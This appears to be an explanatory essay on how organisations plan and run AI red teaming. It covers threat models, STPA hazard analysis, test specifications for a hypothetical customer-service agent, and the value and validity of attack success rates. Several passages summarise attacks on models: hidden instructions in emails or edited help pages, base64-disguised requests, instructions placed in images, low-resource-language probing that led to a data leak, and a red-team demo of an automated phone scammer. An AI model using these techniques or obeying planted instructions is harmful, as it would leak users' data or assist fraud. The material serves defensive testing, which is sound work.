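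Security testers have long faced this problem. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that these testers use threat models to identify the weaknesses real attackers would most likely exploit. They recommend that AI red teams do the same, and consider both how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. Using an earlier review, they also compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cybersecurity red teaming. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, when client and testers normally agree on aims and scope. However, academic researchers often attack a model without a client, so the gap may be smaller in commercial work.

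### The same flaw in different places

Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model could help someone write fiction or summarise patients' records. An invented detail is useful in fiction but could hurt someone if it appeared in a medical record.

Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, apply the same reasoning to content that many developers forbid. A model that helps novelists plan stories may need to describe crimes, but a maths tutor for children doesn't. They conclude that testers should look for breaches of the product's own safety specification before breaches of general ethical principles. They also want tests to cover the whole product, since a safe model can become dangerous once a developer connects it to a payment system or lets it run code. Their position paper comes from Scale AI, which sells data and testing services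 to AI developers, and it offers arguments and examples rather than measurements.

A Canadian case shows how much can depend on the deployment. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot had told a customer whose grandmother had died that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow that. A British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada responsible for the answer and ordered it to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

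If a general-purpose chatbot with no connection to the airline had made the same mistake, Air Canada would probably have owed the customer nothing. He wasn't attacking the chatbot, and a standard library of requests for bomb instructions is unlikely to include a question about bereavement fares. But the lawyer in the website example raised almost the same worry before anyone had built the agent. None of this shows how Air Canada tested its chatbot, or whether better tests would have caught the answer.

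Sometimes the fault lies in the software around the model. Microsoft's red team examined a video-processing AI service and found an outdated component that let an attacker upload a crafted file and reach internal resources. The same model in another product wouldn't have had this problem.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe failures in five parts:

- the *system* under test;
- the *actor*, who may be an attacker or an ordinary user;
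- the *tactics, techniques and procedures* that the actor uses;
- the *weakness* that lets them succeed;
- the *impact*, or the harm that follows.

In the paper's example, the system is an assistant that summarises a person's email. A scammer (the actor) sends a message with a hidden instruction to display a malicious link. The attack exploits a weakness of language models, which often fail to distinguish their developer's instructions from the text they are processing. If the user clicks the link, the impact could be stolen data.

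Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to start with the impact, the last step in this chain, and work backwards to the ways someone could cause it. They think this makes a team more likely to find problems that matter outside the laboratory. For the website agent, the team would start with a stranger obtaining a customer's address, then ask whether the stranger could get it through a trick question, a forged staff login or a badly written database query.

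By October 2024, Microsoft's team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products, but it didn't run a controlled comparison to see whether starting from impacts or from attacks found more.

### Who knows which harms matter

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues studied how people build the collections of adversarial prompts that many testers rely on. They searched two public repositories, invited 76 people who had published or used such datasets, and interviewed the 22 who accepted. Twelve had built their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones. All 22 had computer science backgrounds, 15 were PhD students, and only three came from industry.

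Twenty of the 22 treated red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, in which a good test covers much of that space and often breaks the model. Nineteen looked only at single messages, not conversations. They rarely considered which users a harmful answer would hurt, and none had worked with experts outside computer science on red teaming.

They still had to decide which harms to include. Those who reused a dataset mostly accepted its definitions of harm. One interviewee chose mainly requests for illegal advice, because he thought they were the most important and most straightforward, and ranked fake news about celebrities lower. Another, who was building a dataset about social stigmas, kept the ones that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. But he also began by asking what the application was for, and said that an insurance company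 and a customer-service agent would need different data.

The study covered people who make or reuse public datasets, most of them in universities, so it can't show how companies test their own products. But it matters to companies that buy generic tests, because they are accepting a ranking of risks by the test's creator, who may be a graduate student unfamiliar with their business. They may not realise that they have accepted a ranking.

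Technical staff therefore need help, but they may not need it from a premortem. Microsoft's red team worked with psychologists, sociologists and medical experts on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress. A finance manager and a company lawyer would have contributed little to those guidelines. The red team also identifies possible impacts itself, and defines its categories of harmful content with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. Its experience supports starting from impacts, but doesn't show that a separate strategic exercise is needed to identify them.

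Technical staff also know things that other departments don't. Finance staff, for example, wouldn't know whether the company had rented a large or a small model, which affects which tests are worth running. Larger models can often read text in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, so an attacker can use it to disguise a forbidden request. A small model may not understand the encoding at all, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider testing it for this attack a waste of resources.

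### One-way and two-way versions

Pendleton and colleagues end their blog series by claiming that concerns from higher-level exercises should drive technical red teaming. Earlier in the same post they make a weaker claim, that an organisation only "sometimes" identifies its concern through strategic red teaming. The concern could also come from a customer's complaint or bad press about a competitor.

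Majumdar and colleagues propose that what people learn about the deployment and the organisation should still set priorities for testing the model, but that weaknesses testers find in the model should also lead the organisation to reassess its risks.

Microsoft's red team tested a model that accepts both text and images. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when testers put the malicious instructions on an image. Suppose the company with the website agent plans to let customers send photographs of damaged goods. The people planning this probably won't know that a photograph could be a better way to attack the agent than the chat box. Once testers discover it, the company should reconsider the strategic question of whether to accept photographs at all.

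Read strictly, the one-way version would give the testers no reason to ask that question, and possibly no reason to test the photographs. The two-way version is clearly better, but it takes more work because somebody has to reconvene people from several departments after they have returned to their own jobs. Majumdar and colleagues admit that their proposals are hard to coordinate, and they don't say how serious a finding must be to reopen the discussion. Without a threshold, the group might meet over trivial findings or fail to meet over serious ones.

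### Harms that nobody listed

If a company chooses its tests from concerns raised in a meeting, testers may never look for a harm that nobody in the meeting imagined. Inie and colleagues' research gives some idea of what the company could miss. They interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, starting with those most active in the online forums where people shared ways round a model's restrictions. The participants included research scientists, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

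Few of the interviewees worked to a plan. Many were curious or enjoyed the challenge. One likened the activity to hacking at something with a machete, and another to alchemy, in which people mix things they don't understand and see what works. The researchers labelled some interview passages "accidental discovery" and "goal: no goal". Yet people playing like this were publishing failures within hours of each big company's release of a new model.

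That is good evidence that unplanned exploration finds problems, but not that it finds more than planned testing would in the same time. The researchers looked for people already prominent for breaking models, and nobody counted the sessions that produced nothing. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that formal red teams may work differently. They also report that people who have tried to define red teaming generally agree that it needs a target.

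Giving testers a target needn't stop them from improvising. The concern that "a visitor obtains another customer's address" describes an outcome without specifying how it happens. In one operation, Microsoft's red team wrote prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of a product's internal functions. It then hid instructions in material the model would read, which made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. Almost any planning meeting would have listed the leak of private data as a risk, though probably without foreseeing that sequence of steps.

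So a list of concerns is much more likely to leave out a harm than to prevent a clever attack, and the objection is strong on this point. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, measure only harms that people have already thought of. They describe a red team that noticed newer models were persuasive and wondered whether a scammer could use one. The team got a model to accept the task, gave it advice on persuasion techniques, and connected it to software that turned its text into speech and a victim's speech into text. This produced a demonstration of an automated telephone scammer. The idea came from testers who had noticed a new ability, and a company's list of reputational worries might well have left it out.

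Alvarado Garcia and colleagues describe a similar trade-off. One interviewee fixed 22 categories of risk before testing began, while another collected real conversations and sorted them into six groups afterwards. Fixed categories keep a study on its subject but may miss unexpected harms. Categories drawn from the results can capture such harms but depend more on the judgement of whoever does the sorting.

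Wang and colleagues argue firmly for testing against a product's specification, but they also want testers to look for harms outside it. A specification can't cover threats that didn't exist when someone wrote it, and it may have gaps its owner would like to know about. Looking outside the specification will miss some harms too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a survey of research needs, warns that red teams sometimes fail to find vulnerabilities and that systems which behave safely in simple settings can fail in more complex ones.

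### Risks that managers leave out

People in a meeting may also leave out a harm that they have all thought of. Wang and colleagues observe that a company may benefit from an addictive AI product, although it could be unhealthy for some vulnerable users. If the product team writes the safety specification, it may well list engagement as a goal and not mention dependence. Testers who check the product against that specification would find nothing wrong.

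Sinha and colleagues recommend rules that would make this easier. The host organisation defines the scope, the attackers to imitate and the priorities, and the red team contributes its experience but follows the host's goals. This is reasonable because the host owns the system and has to live with the consequences of the test. But a red team that follows these rules in good faith will also leave untested whatever the host has left out.

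In their literature review, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that definitions of risk reflect the priorities of whoever has the power to decide what to test. Policy teams may focus on legal compliance and reputation, while users from marginalised groups may worry more about coded insults that few tests cover. Their interviews don't show managers concealing risks, but experiments by Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a department could leave its own mistakes off a list without meaning to hide them.

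One reply is to let testers and staff from other departments add concerns, and to record who removed a concern from the list and why. The two-way version also helps, because a manager will find it harder to ignore a customer's address on a tester's screen than a line in meeting notes. Leaving the whole choice to technical staff wouldn't solve the problem, since they have their own blind spots and work for the same employer. These answers are partial because any remedy inside the company needs the consent of the people it might embarrass. None of these papers tests whether such remedies work.

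### Models without a particular use

The developer of a general-purpose model can't hold a premortem about the website agent, because it doesn't know that the agent will exist. Its customers may use the model to tutor children, summarise contracts or write horror stories, and a reply that would be a failure in one use could be what the customer wants in another.

Developers can still set priorities. Some outputs, such as accurate instructions for making a biological weapon, would be dangerous in nearly any deployment. Some weaknesses also affect many products. Wang and colleagues give the example of a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past restrictions that works on many models. If a model has no clear policy to test against, they suggest that testers infer a plausible one from common industry practice or the developer's stated goals. The company that deploys the model can then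 test what only it knows about, such as its refund rules and its connection to the customer database.

This division of work is sensible, but each side can easily assume that the other has dealt with a problem. It is also harder to arrange for open models, which anyone can download and retrain to remove the safeguards. Sinha and colleagues note that developers can't repair a weakness in such a model after release. These developers would have to foresee more uses than anyone else, with the least chance to correct a mistake.

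Wang and colleagues also discuss an alternative to their own position. Tests against each product's policy may miss AI's effects on society as a whole, because they don't count harms that no company has forbidden. Researchers who want to study those effects would need to choose a moral standard openly and test models against it. People will disagree about the standard, but a company's list of concerns isn't neutral either.

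### How much testing to leave open

An organisation that accepts these objections could reserve part of its testing for open exploration, in which testers follow their curiosity and report anything that worries them. Sinha and colleagues leave room for speculative threat models, especially in research, as long as testers keep them realistic. Wang and colleagues ask for wide probing beyond the specification, and Bullwinkel and colleagues describe doing something similar. None of them says how much of the testing should be open exploration, or reports an experiment that could settle the question.

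Such an experiment would be awkward to design. Researchers could give several teams the same system and the same number of days, vary how much time each team spent on listed concerns, and count the serious problems each found. To know what the teams had missed, the researchers would probably plant some flaws. But somebody would already have imagined those flaws, which would favour the teams that spent more time on the list.

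For now, the share of testing given to exploration is a matter of judgement. It should probably be larger for a company's first AI agent than for its fifth, because people with no experience of such agents will write a poor list. Some exploration should happen early enough for its results to change the targeted tests. The company could record whether each serious finding came from the list or from exploration, so that after a few rounds it would have some figures of its own. If the explorers keep finding harms that belonged on the list, they should get more time, and someone should ask why the meeting missed those harms.

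## From an organisational concern to a test specification

Suppose the company asks its testers to investigate the concern that "the agent reveals private customer information". They ask the agent for the chief executive's phone number, it refuses, and they report that it doesn't leak. But the people in the meeting were worried about customers' information, which this test didn't cover.

Pendleton and colleagues pass over this stage quickly. Once the organisation has a concern, they leave it to the tactical team to pick its tools. A *test specification* is the document that should come in between. It states what a technical test tries to show, on which system, what counts as failure and which decision depends on the result. To write one, the company has to answer ten questions:

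1. What is the concern, in the words of the people who raised it?
2. Whom would it harm?
3. Who could cause the harm, with what access and means, and why?
4. By what path through the system could it happen?
5. What would a tester see if it happened?
6. How bad would it be?
7. What method will the testers use?
8. How many attempts will they make?
9. When will they stop?
10. What decision depends on the result?

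The order of the questions is only a guide. It helps to consider the tenth early, because a test that can't change any decision isn't worth designing. Japan's AI safety institute (AISI Japan) red-teamed a system that looks up documents before it answers, much as the website agent would. Its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) includes sample risk scenarios, attack scenarios and results that companies can copy.

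### People harmed and threat models

The concern about the website agent was initially about the company's reputation, but a leak would harm customers first. Most people whose address leaked would be annoyed, but somebody hiding from a violent former partner could be in danger. If the specification mentions only reputation, testers may treat the leak of a single address as minor because no newspaper would report it.

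The threat model comes next. CSET illustrates how it shapes a test with a bank that hires a red team to break into its vault. If the bank fears burglars who sneak past physical defences, it should give the team lockpicks and rope. If it fears a con artist who talks an employee into opening the vault, it should give them personnel files. Lockpicks wouldn't help the con artist and might make the employee suspicious. A bank that hands out the wrong equipment may conclude that its vault is secure when nobody has tried the attack it feared.

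CSET's threat models for AI systems cover the system and what it can access, the people involved, the weakness, the effects of a failure and a possible defence. In one, a company assistant can read and send email and see private data, and attackers give it hidden instructions to send them that data. In another, a general chatbot gives false legal advice to people with no legal training, who may then face penalties for using it in court. Like Air Canada's customer, these users mean no harm, so testers should ask the chatbot honest questions as well as try to trick it.

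The threat model also limits what the testers may use. If the company is worried about a visitor who has only the chat window, the testers should have only the chat window too. Breaking in with a database password would not show what that visitor could do. If the company is worried about a disgruntled employee who edits the help pages, the testers need a copy of those pages that they can edit.

### Paths with an attacker

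A threat model gives the start and end of an attack, but testers still have to work out the steps between them. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, do this for agents that read emails, bills or web pages in which an attacker has hidden instructions. Their attacker has one chance to place text in one outside source, can't change what the user asks for, and can't intervene once the agent has started. They list, in order, the actions that would complete the attack and measure how far the agent gets through them.

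In the disgruntled employee scenario, the agent might open an altered help page, look up another customer's order and repeat the address in its reply. If it looks up the order but leaves out the address, the attack has failed, but the company should still want to know how far it got. Testers who record only the final result would miss the lookup.

Zhu and Yang used partial progress to train a program that writes attacks. In a simulated Slack workplace, its attacks succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best earlier automatic method. The program had information about which actions the attack required, so the comparison doesn't show how well an outsider would do. Zhu and Yang also warn that a weak agent may look safe only because it can't complete its tasks. For example, a website agent won't leak customers' orders if it can't find them. Testers should include some ordinary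 questions and check that the agent answers them.

Sometimes the path doesn't go through the model. Most McDonald's franchisees used a recruitment platform called McHire, where applicants chatted with a bot named Olivia. The security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry looked into it after seeing complaints on Reddit about the bot's nonsensical answers. In *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, they report that they found two serious faults within a few hours. The login page for restaurant owners accepted 123456 as both username and password, and an internal interface let the researchers open any applicant's chats. Together, the faults exposed the personal data of more than 64 million applicants.

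Communications of the ACM explains the second fault, an *insecure direct object reference*, which lets users see other people's records by changing a number or a link. McDonald's said the researchers had viewed only five records. Nobody had to fool the chatbot, and testing its replies would not have found either fault.

### Paths with no attacker

An agent can leak private information without an attacker, even when every tool works as it should. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user adds an appointment that clashes with a work meeting, and the appointment is for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues about the change, including details of the appointment.

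Doshi and colleagues look for such paths with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method that the aviation industry uses. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates the idea behind it with the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. No part of any car had failed, but when the ferries moved, the devices disabled the rental cars on board, and the service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

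STPA works backwards from the harm, as Microsoft's red team does. A *loss* is anything that the system's stakeholders would find unacceptable, and Leveson and Thomas include leaks of sensitive information. A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. For the website agent, the hazard is that the service shows someone another customer's details. Analysts who instead write "the model ignores its instructions" as the hazard are naming only one possible cause, and are likely to overlook the others.

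The analysts then draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. The customer-service manager writes the agent's instructions. The website indicates to the agent whose records it may read, and the agent sends requests to the order database, which returns records. Support staff read a sample of the chats and can switch the agent off.

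Next, the analysts go through each of these actions and look for *unsafe control actions*, meaning situations in which the action, or its absence, would lead to the hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types. When the website tells the agent whose records it may read, they could be:

- The website doesn't name a customer, so the agent can read everyone's records.
- The website names the wrong customer.
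- The website names the right customer too late, after the agent has searched the whole database.
- The website leaves the permission in place too long, after the customer has left a library computer and someone else has sat down.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete. Every unsafe action belongs to one of them, but the analysts may still not think of the library computer.

Finally, the analysts write *loss scenarios*, which explain why an unsafe action might occur. Leveson and Thomas advise against a bare list of causes, since several causes often combine. For example, a separated couple still share an email address, which the website uses to identify customers. One of them asks the agent where "my order" is, and the agent replies with the other's new home address. Nobody attacked the system, and each part did what its designers intended. For security, Leveson and Thomas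 also advise considering how an adversary could cause the same flaw. For instance, a stranger might open a new account with somebody else's email address.

Leveson and Thomas suggest using such scenarios to define test cases, and this one needs little further work. The testers create two fictional customers who share an email address but live in different homes, sign in as one of them and ask about the order.

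Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, tried a modified version of STPA on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, which is about as harmless as the website agent. GPT-4o did much of the work under human supervision. They listed 20 groups with a stake in the chatbot, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Finding the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. Some were obvious, such as wrong answers, but the researchers hadn't expected others, such as sending walkers out in dangerous conditions. They then designed a dashboard for monitoring the chatbot, analysed that as well, and found that nothing in their design ensured that anyone would look at it.

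Fifty hazards is far more than the maximum of about ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend. Some of the 50 describe missing features, such as a lack of personalised recommendations. A company that tested for all 50 would again have more tests than it could run.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to a model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin system, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. It identifies scenarios that traditional STPA doesn't usually consider, in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what a system can do without a matching change in its safeguards. If the website agent's supplier replaces the model, earlier test results may no longer apply. The specification should therefore name the version under test and require a new test after any change.

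They also noticed that software can gain control without anyone redesigning it. If a hospital makes its doctors use the sepsis warnings, the model constrains decisions it was only supposed to inform. Something similar would happen if the company told its support staff never to contradict the website agent.

Evidence for using STPA on AI is still thin. Leveson and Thomas claim that it finds everything older methods of hazard analysis find, and more, at much lower cost, but Leveson helped to create it. Hong and colleagues call it labour-intensive and say that most software developers lack the expertise to use it. Both could be right, since the older methods are expensive too. None of these three AI applications compared STPA with a premortem or counted how many of its scenarios later happened. A company with a small budget could reasonably reserve STPA for the one or two concerns that would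 do the most harm.

### Failures that a tester can see

A scenario is ready for testing when two testers would agree on whether it has happened. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) describes VERA, a system that turns general risks into tests for agents and discards any test whose result depends on the agent's internal reasoning. It could keep a test for "The reply contains another customer's address" but would have to discard one for "The agent tries to deceive the customer", because testers can't see what the agent is trying to do. VERA also records each test's setup steps and replays them exactly, so that every attempt begins from the same state. Otherwise, if one attempt changed an order, the next would start with the changed order.

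According to *ASEval* (2026), a test for an agent needs not only a prompt but also a workspace, a coherent task that takes several turns, and natural places for an attacker to insert text. For the website agent, the testers could fill a copy of the database with invented customers, each with an address that appears nowhere else. If one of those addresses turned up in the wrong chat, the model could not plausibly have guessed it, and no real customer would be harmed. The testers would also need a rule for partial leaks, such as a street name without a house number.

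Running the same test without the attack helps show whether the attack caused the failure. *SafeSearch* (2025), which covers agents that search the web, tries out each new test on a baseline agent twice, once with a harmless search tool and once with a manipulated one. If the website agent gives out other people's addresses even when nobody attacks it, the attack isn't the cause, and blocking it won't stop the leak.

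The company should also rate the severity of each possible outcome before it sees any test results. Once it has them, people who want to launch the system will be tempted to describe whatever the testers found as minor.

### Tools, attempts and stopping

CSET surveyed 23 resources for AI red teaming, found 18 that could run tests directly, and placed those 18 on a range between two types. *Benchmark-style tools*, such as NVIDIA's Garak, send a fixed set of prompts. They are convenient, but their threat model is built in. Garak concentrates on prompt injection, in which an attacker's text makes a model disregard its earlier instructions. It wouldn't detect that a separated couple share an email address. *Evaluation harnesses*, such as Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute, provide software for running tests that testers write themselves, which takes more work and some programming.

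Pendleton and colleagues recommend Garak and four other tools as a starting point, but acknowledge that most such tools are for testing language models. For an agent with a particular job, they want the developers to design the attacks with people from the rest of the organisation and safety and security experts. The specification is a sensible place to do that, since a lawyer can comment on a scenario without knowing how to program a test harness.

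More than half of the tools that CSET assessed use another AI model to judge the replies, and CSET found nothing in the tools' documentation about how reliable those judgements are. The website agent's testers could avoid most of this problem by searching the replies for the invented addresses and having a person read anything doubtful. They should also keep every conversation in full, because a tool that reports only the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the failure, won't show which record leaked or how.

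The testing software may also have faults. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to analyse hazards. The hazards it identified included unlogged calls to the model and outputs that the tool attributed to the wrong model version. Testers of the website agent should therefore record the model's version, the agent's instructions and its permissions with every result.

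The number of attempts needed depends on the path. A web page that shows the wrong customer's chat will probably do so every time, so a few tries are enough. A language model may refuse fifty times and comply on the fifty-first. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of causing a leak, 300 attempts would produce at least one leak about 95% of the time. Repeating a single trick 300 times would provide much less evidence about other tricks.

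Without a stopping rule, testers may continue until they find something or give up when they get bored, so nobody can compare one round with the next. If a single leak would prevent the launch, they can stop once a second tester has reproduced one. After the repair, they should restart the count.

### The website agent's specification

A complete specification for the website agent might look like this, with invented numbers throughout. Four entries are the same for every path:

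- *Concern:* The agent reveals private customer information.
- *People harmed:* Customers whose details leak, above all anyone who keeps an address secret for safety, and then the company.
- *Severity:* Critical if the leak identifies a customer's home, even once. Serious if it reveals what a customer bought. Minor if it reveals only that somebody is a customer.
- *Decision:* The executive in charge of customer service will give the agent access to orders only if the tests produce no critical or serious leak. Otherwise, the agent will launch with access to the help pages alone.

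The other six entries depend on the path:

| | A stranger tricks the model | Two customers share an email address | The chat-history page shows the wrong chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threat model** | A visitor with no account and only the chat window wants a particular customer's address | A signed-in customer with no bad intentions asks about "my order" | A signed-in customer changes the number in a web address, out of curiosity or malice |
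| **Path** | The visitor persuades the agent to look up someone else's order and repeat the address | The website identifies customers by email address, so the agent opens the other person's order | The server sends whichever chat has that number without checking whose it is; the model plays no part |
| **Observable failure** | A private detail of any invented customer appears in the chat | A private detail of the other customer appears in the chat | A chat from another test account appears on the page |
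| **Method** | Testers invent attacks for two days, then a harness repeats the 20 most promising | A harness runs scripted conversations with ten pairs of invented customers | Testers sign in to one account and request chats that belong to another |
| **Attempts** | 300 (each attack 15 times), plus 50 ordinary questions | 200 (each pair 20 times) | 20 (ten chats from each of two accounts) |
| **Stopping rule** | After all the attempts, or when a second tester reproduces a critical or serious leak | The same | After 20 attempts, or at the first leak |

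All tests should also stop at once if a real customer's details appear, because that would mean the copy of the database isn't safe.

The right-hand column describes an ordinary software failure of the kind that Carroll and Curry found in McHire. A customer whose chat is exposed won't care whether the model was at fault, but the repairs differ greatly. The company could stop the stranger by narrowing the agent's access to the database. For the couple, it needs another way to identify customers. The chat-history page needs a check on the server, which a programmer might add in an afternoon.

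### When a test is worth running

Before ordering these tests, the company should ask whether it needs them all. One concern is that a visitor could reach other people's records through the agent's connection to the database. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a flaw is 0.2, that the flaw would cost $1,000,000, including the harm to customers, and that a complete fix costs $50,000.

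If the company launches without testing or fixing the connection, its expected cost is 0.2 × 1,000,000, or 200,000. If it fixes the connection without testing, it pays 50,000 whether or not there is a flaw. With no test available, it should pay for the fix.

A perfect test would let the company pay for the fix only if it needed it. The expected cost would then be 0.2 × 50,000, or 10,000. This is 40,000 less than fixing without a test, so 40,000 is the most the company should pay for the test.

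Real tests miss things. Suppose a test catches 80% of flaws and never raises a false alarm. The company has to allow for two costs:

- The test finds a flaw and the company fixes it: 0.2 × 0.8 × 50,000 = 8,000.
- The test misses a flaw and the company suffers the loss: 0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000,000 = 40,000.

The total is 48,000, only 2,000 less than fixing without a test. A couple of days of a tester's time could easily cost more than the 2,000 saved.

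The test is worth so little because, even after a clean result, the chance of a flaw is still about 4.8% (0.04 ÷ 0.84). The expected loss is then about 47,600, nearly the price of the fix. If the test caught fewer than about 79% of flaws, the company would do better to pay for the fix even after a clean result, so the test couldn't change the decision and would be worth nothing.

The answer changes if the fix is expensive. The table compares the original example with one in which the fix costs 300,000, perhaps because the company would have to rebuild its order system:

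| Expected cost | Fix costs 50,000 | Fix costs 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch without testing or fixing | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Fix without testing | 50,000 | 300,000 |
| Perfect test, then fix if needed | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Test that catches 80%, then fix if it finds a flaw | 48,000 | 88,000 |
| **Value of the perfect test** | 40,000 | 140,000 |
| **Value of the test that catches 80%** | 2,000 | 112,000 |

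When the fix is expensive, the best choice without a test is to launch and accept the risk, at an expected cost of 200,000. The same imperfect test is now worth 112,000, because it could help the company avoid either a large loss or a large, unnecessary repair.

These calculations depend on a guessed probability. STPA can't be used to estimate it, because the method considers worst cases and deliberately ignores how likely they are. The company can at least repeat the calculations with a higher and a lower guess to see whether the decision changes. It should also question whether a "complete fix" really is complete, because a repair that only seems complete needs testing as well.

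Doshi and colleagues also argue for fixing some problems by design. Safeguards that rely on another model to spot trouble make a leak less likely, but a persistent attacker may need to succeed only once. They prefer software outside the agent that checks each action and blocks forbidden ones. For the calendar agent, they turn the requirement that emails mustn't include private information unless the user authorises it into a rule that software can enforce: event details are private from anyone not attending, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient.

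They checked the idea with Alloy, a program that searches a formal model of a system for ways to break a rule. Alloy quickly found leaks when the model had no safeguards. After the safeguards were added, it found none in the sequences of actions it searched, and the agent could still reschedule an event and email the participants. However, they tested only a model of the design and had yet to build the software that would enforce the rules on a working agent. The rules also depend on somebody labelling private data correctly, and strict rules make an agent less useful. The most cautious version would stop the calendar agent from sending any email after it had read the calendar.

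The equivalent for the website agent is a database that returns only the signed-in customer's records, whatever the agent requests. If this restriction costs about 50,000, the company should build it and cancel most of the 300 attempts to trick the model. It would still need a short test of the restriction, in which a tester signs in as one customer and requests another's record directly. The company should also keep the chat-history test, because it takes perhaps an hour.

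Wrong answers about refunds are harder to prevent. No database setting will make the agent's answers correct, and having staff approve every reply would remove most of the reason for building the agent. Because staff review is so expensive, the company has much more to gain from finding out how often the agent gets refunds wrong, and should spend more of its testing budget on this.

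## What a technical result tells the risk owner

Suppose the testers finish their 300 attempts to trick the website agent and report an attack success rate of 0%. The executive in charge of customer service has to decide whether the agent gets access to orders. The result means only that these attacks, on this version of the agent, produced no leak that anyone noticed, but the executive could easily take it to mean that the agent doesn't leak. How much more the executive can conclude depends on how the testers ran and scored the attempts, and on how closely the attempts resemble what real visitors will do.

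### How attempts become a rate

In each attempt, a person or program sends the system an attack, and a *judge* decides whether the reply counts as a failure. Each failure counts towards the attack success rate. The judge may be a person, a program that searches the reply for certain words, or another language model.

Garak, NVIDIA's free scanner, automates all of this. According to *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the user names a model and Garak runs every *probe* it has, unless the user specifies otherwise. Each probe looks for one kind of failure, such as repeating training data or writing malware. Programs called *detectors* score the replies. Garak sends each prompt ten times by default, so a score of 840 acceptable replies out of 840 would come from only 84 different prompts.

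PyRIT, Microsoft's framework for such tests (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, *PyRIT*, 2024), is more like a construction kit. It can run an attack over several turns of conversation, work with images and sound as well as text, and score replies in several ways. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, complain that PyRIT's users must know which attacks suit a target and how to combine them. Dheekonda helped create PyRIT, but he and his co-authors now work for Dreadnode, which makes a competing tool.

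PyRIT and Garak were still getting regular updates in autumn 2026. Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* dates PyRIT 1.0.0 to 24 July and 1.1.0 to 4 September, and Rubinlake's *Garak Assess* lists Garak releases in May, August and September.

Updates to a testing tool add new attacks but make old results harder to compare with new ones. Garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* explains how the tool can reduce a run to one number between 1 and 5, where 5 is best. Garak grades each pairing of probe and detector twice, once on the share of attempts that the model passed and once on how that share compares with other models' results. It keeps the worse grade, then averages the grades, giving the most important probes double weight. The same model will probably get a lower score from a newer version of Garak, so the documentation tells users to compare scores only if the version and settings match. It also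 warns that relying on the score instead of the full report is a security risk "without exceptions".

Keeping the worse of the two grades is sensible. Garak's *Calibration* describes the comparison group as a selection of state-of-the-art models. If all of those models leak, an agent that leaks slightly less would look good by comparison.

Dreadnode's red-teaming tool is an AI agent. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attacks, runs them and writes up the results. Dheekonda and colleagues claim that this cuts weeks of work to hours, and report a success rate of about 85% against Meta's Llama Scout, but these are the vendor's figures for its own product.

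### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They start with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Each rate is an *estimate* of an *estimand*, the three-year survival rate among everyone who might get that treatment. Comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other would be invalid because the estimands differ.

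An attack success rate is also an estimate, but testers often don't say of what. Chouldechova and colleagues propose that they define the estimand with a *probabilistic threat model*, which has three parts:

- *Success criteria* state which replies count as failures, as an ideal judge would decide.
- A *goal distribution* states which harmful things attackers ask for, and how often they ask for each.
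- *Conditions* state what the attackers know, what resources they have and what limits they work under.

An ordinary threat model lacks the goal distribution. The website agent's threat model includes a stranger who wants a particular customer's address. A probabilistic version would also include the shares of hostile visitors who want addresses and, say, purchase histories. The company can hardly know these shares before launch, so any single rate it calculates will rest partly on a guess.

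On this account, two rates are comparable if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*) and each rate measures its quantity accurately (*measurement validity*). Chouldechova and colleagues found that a comparison published by Huang and colleagues in 2023 failed the first condition. Huang and colleagues reported that their own attack, which varies the settings that control how a model picks its words, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model. A rival attack, which adds a computed string of characters to the request, succeeded on 31%.

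The researchers generated one reply to each request for the rival attack. For their own, they generated 392 replies to each request, eight at each of 49 settings, and used a scoring program to pick the most promising. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The 89% and the 31% therefore measure different things, and the gap between them can't show which attack is better.

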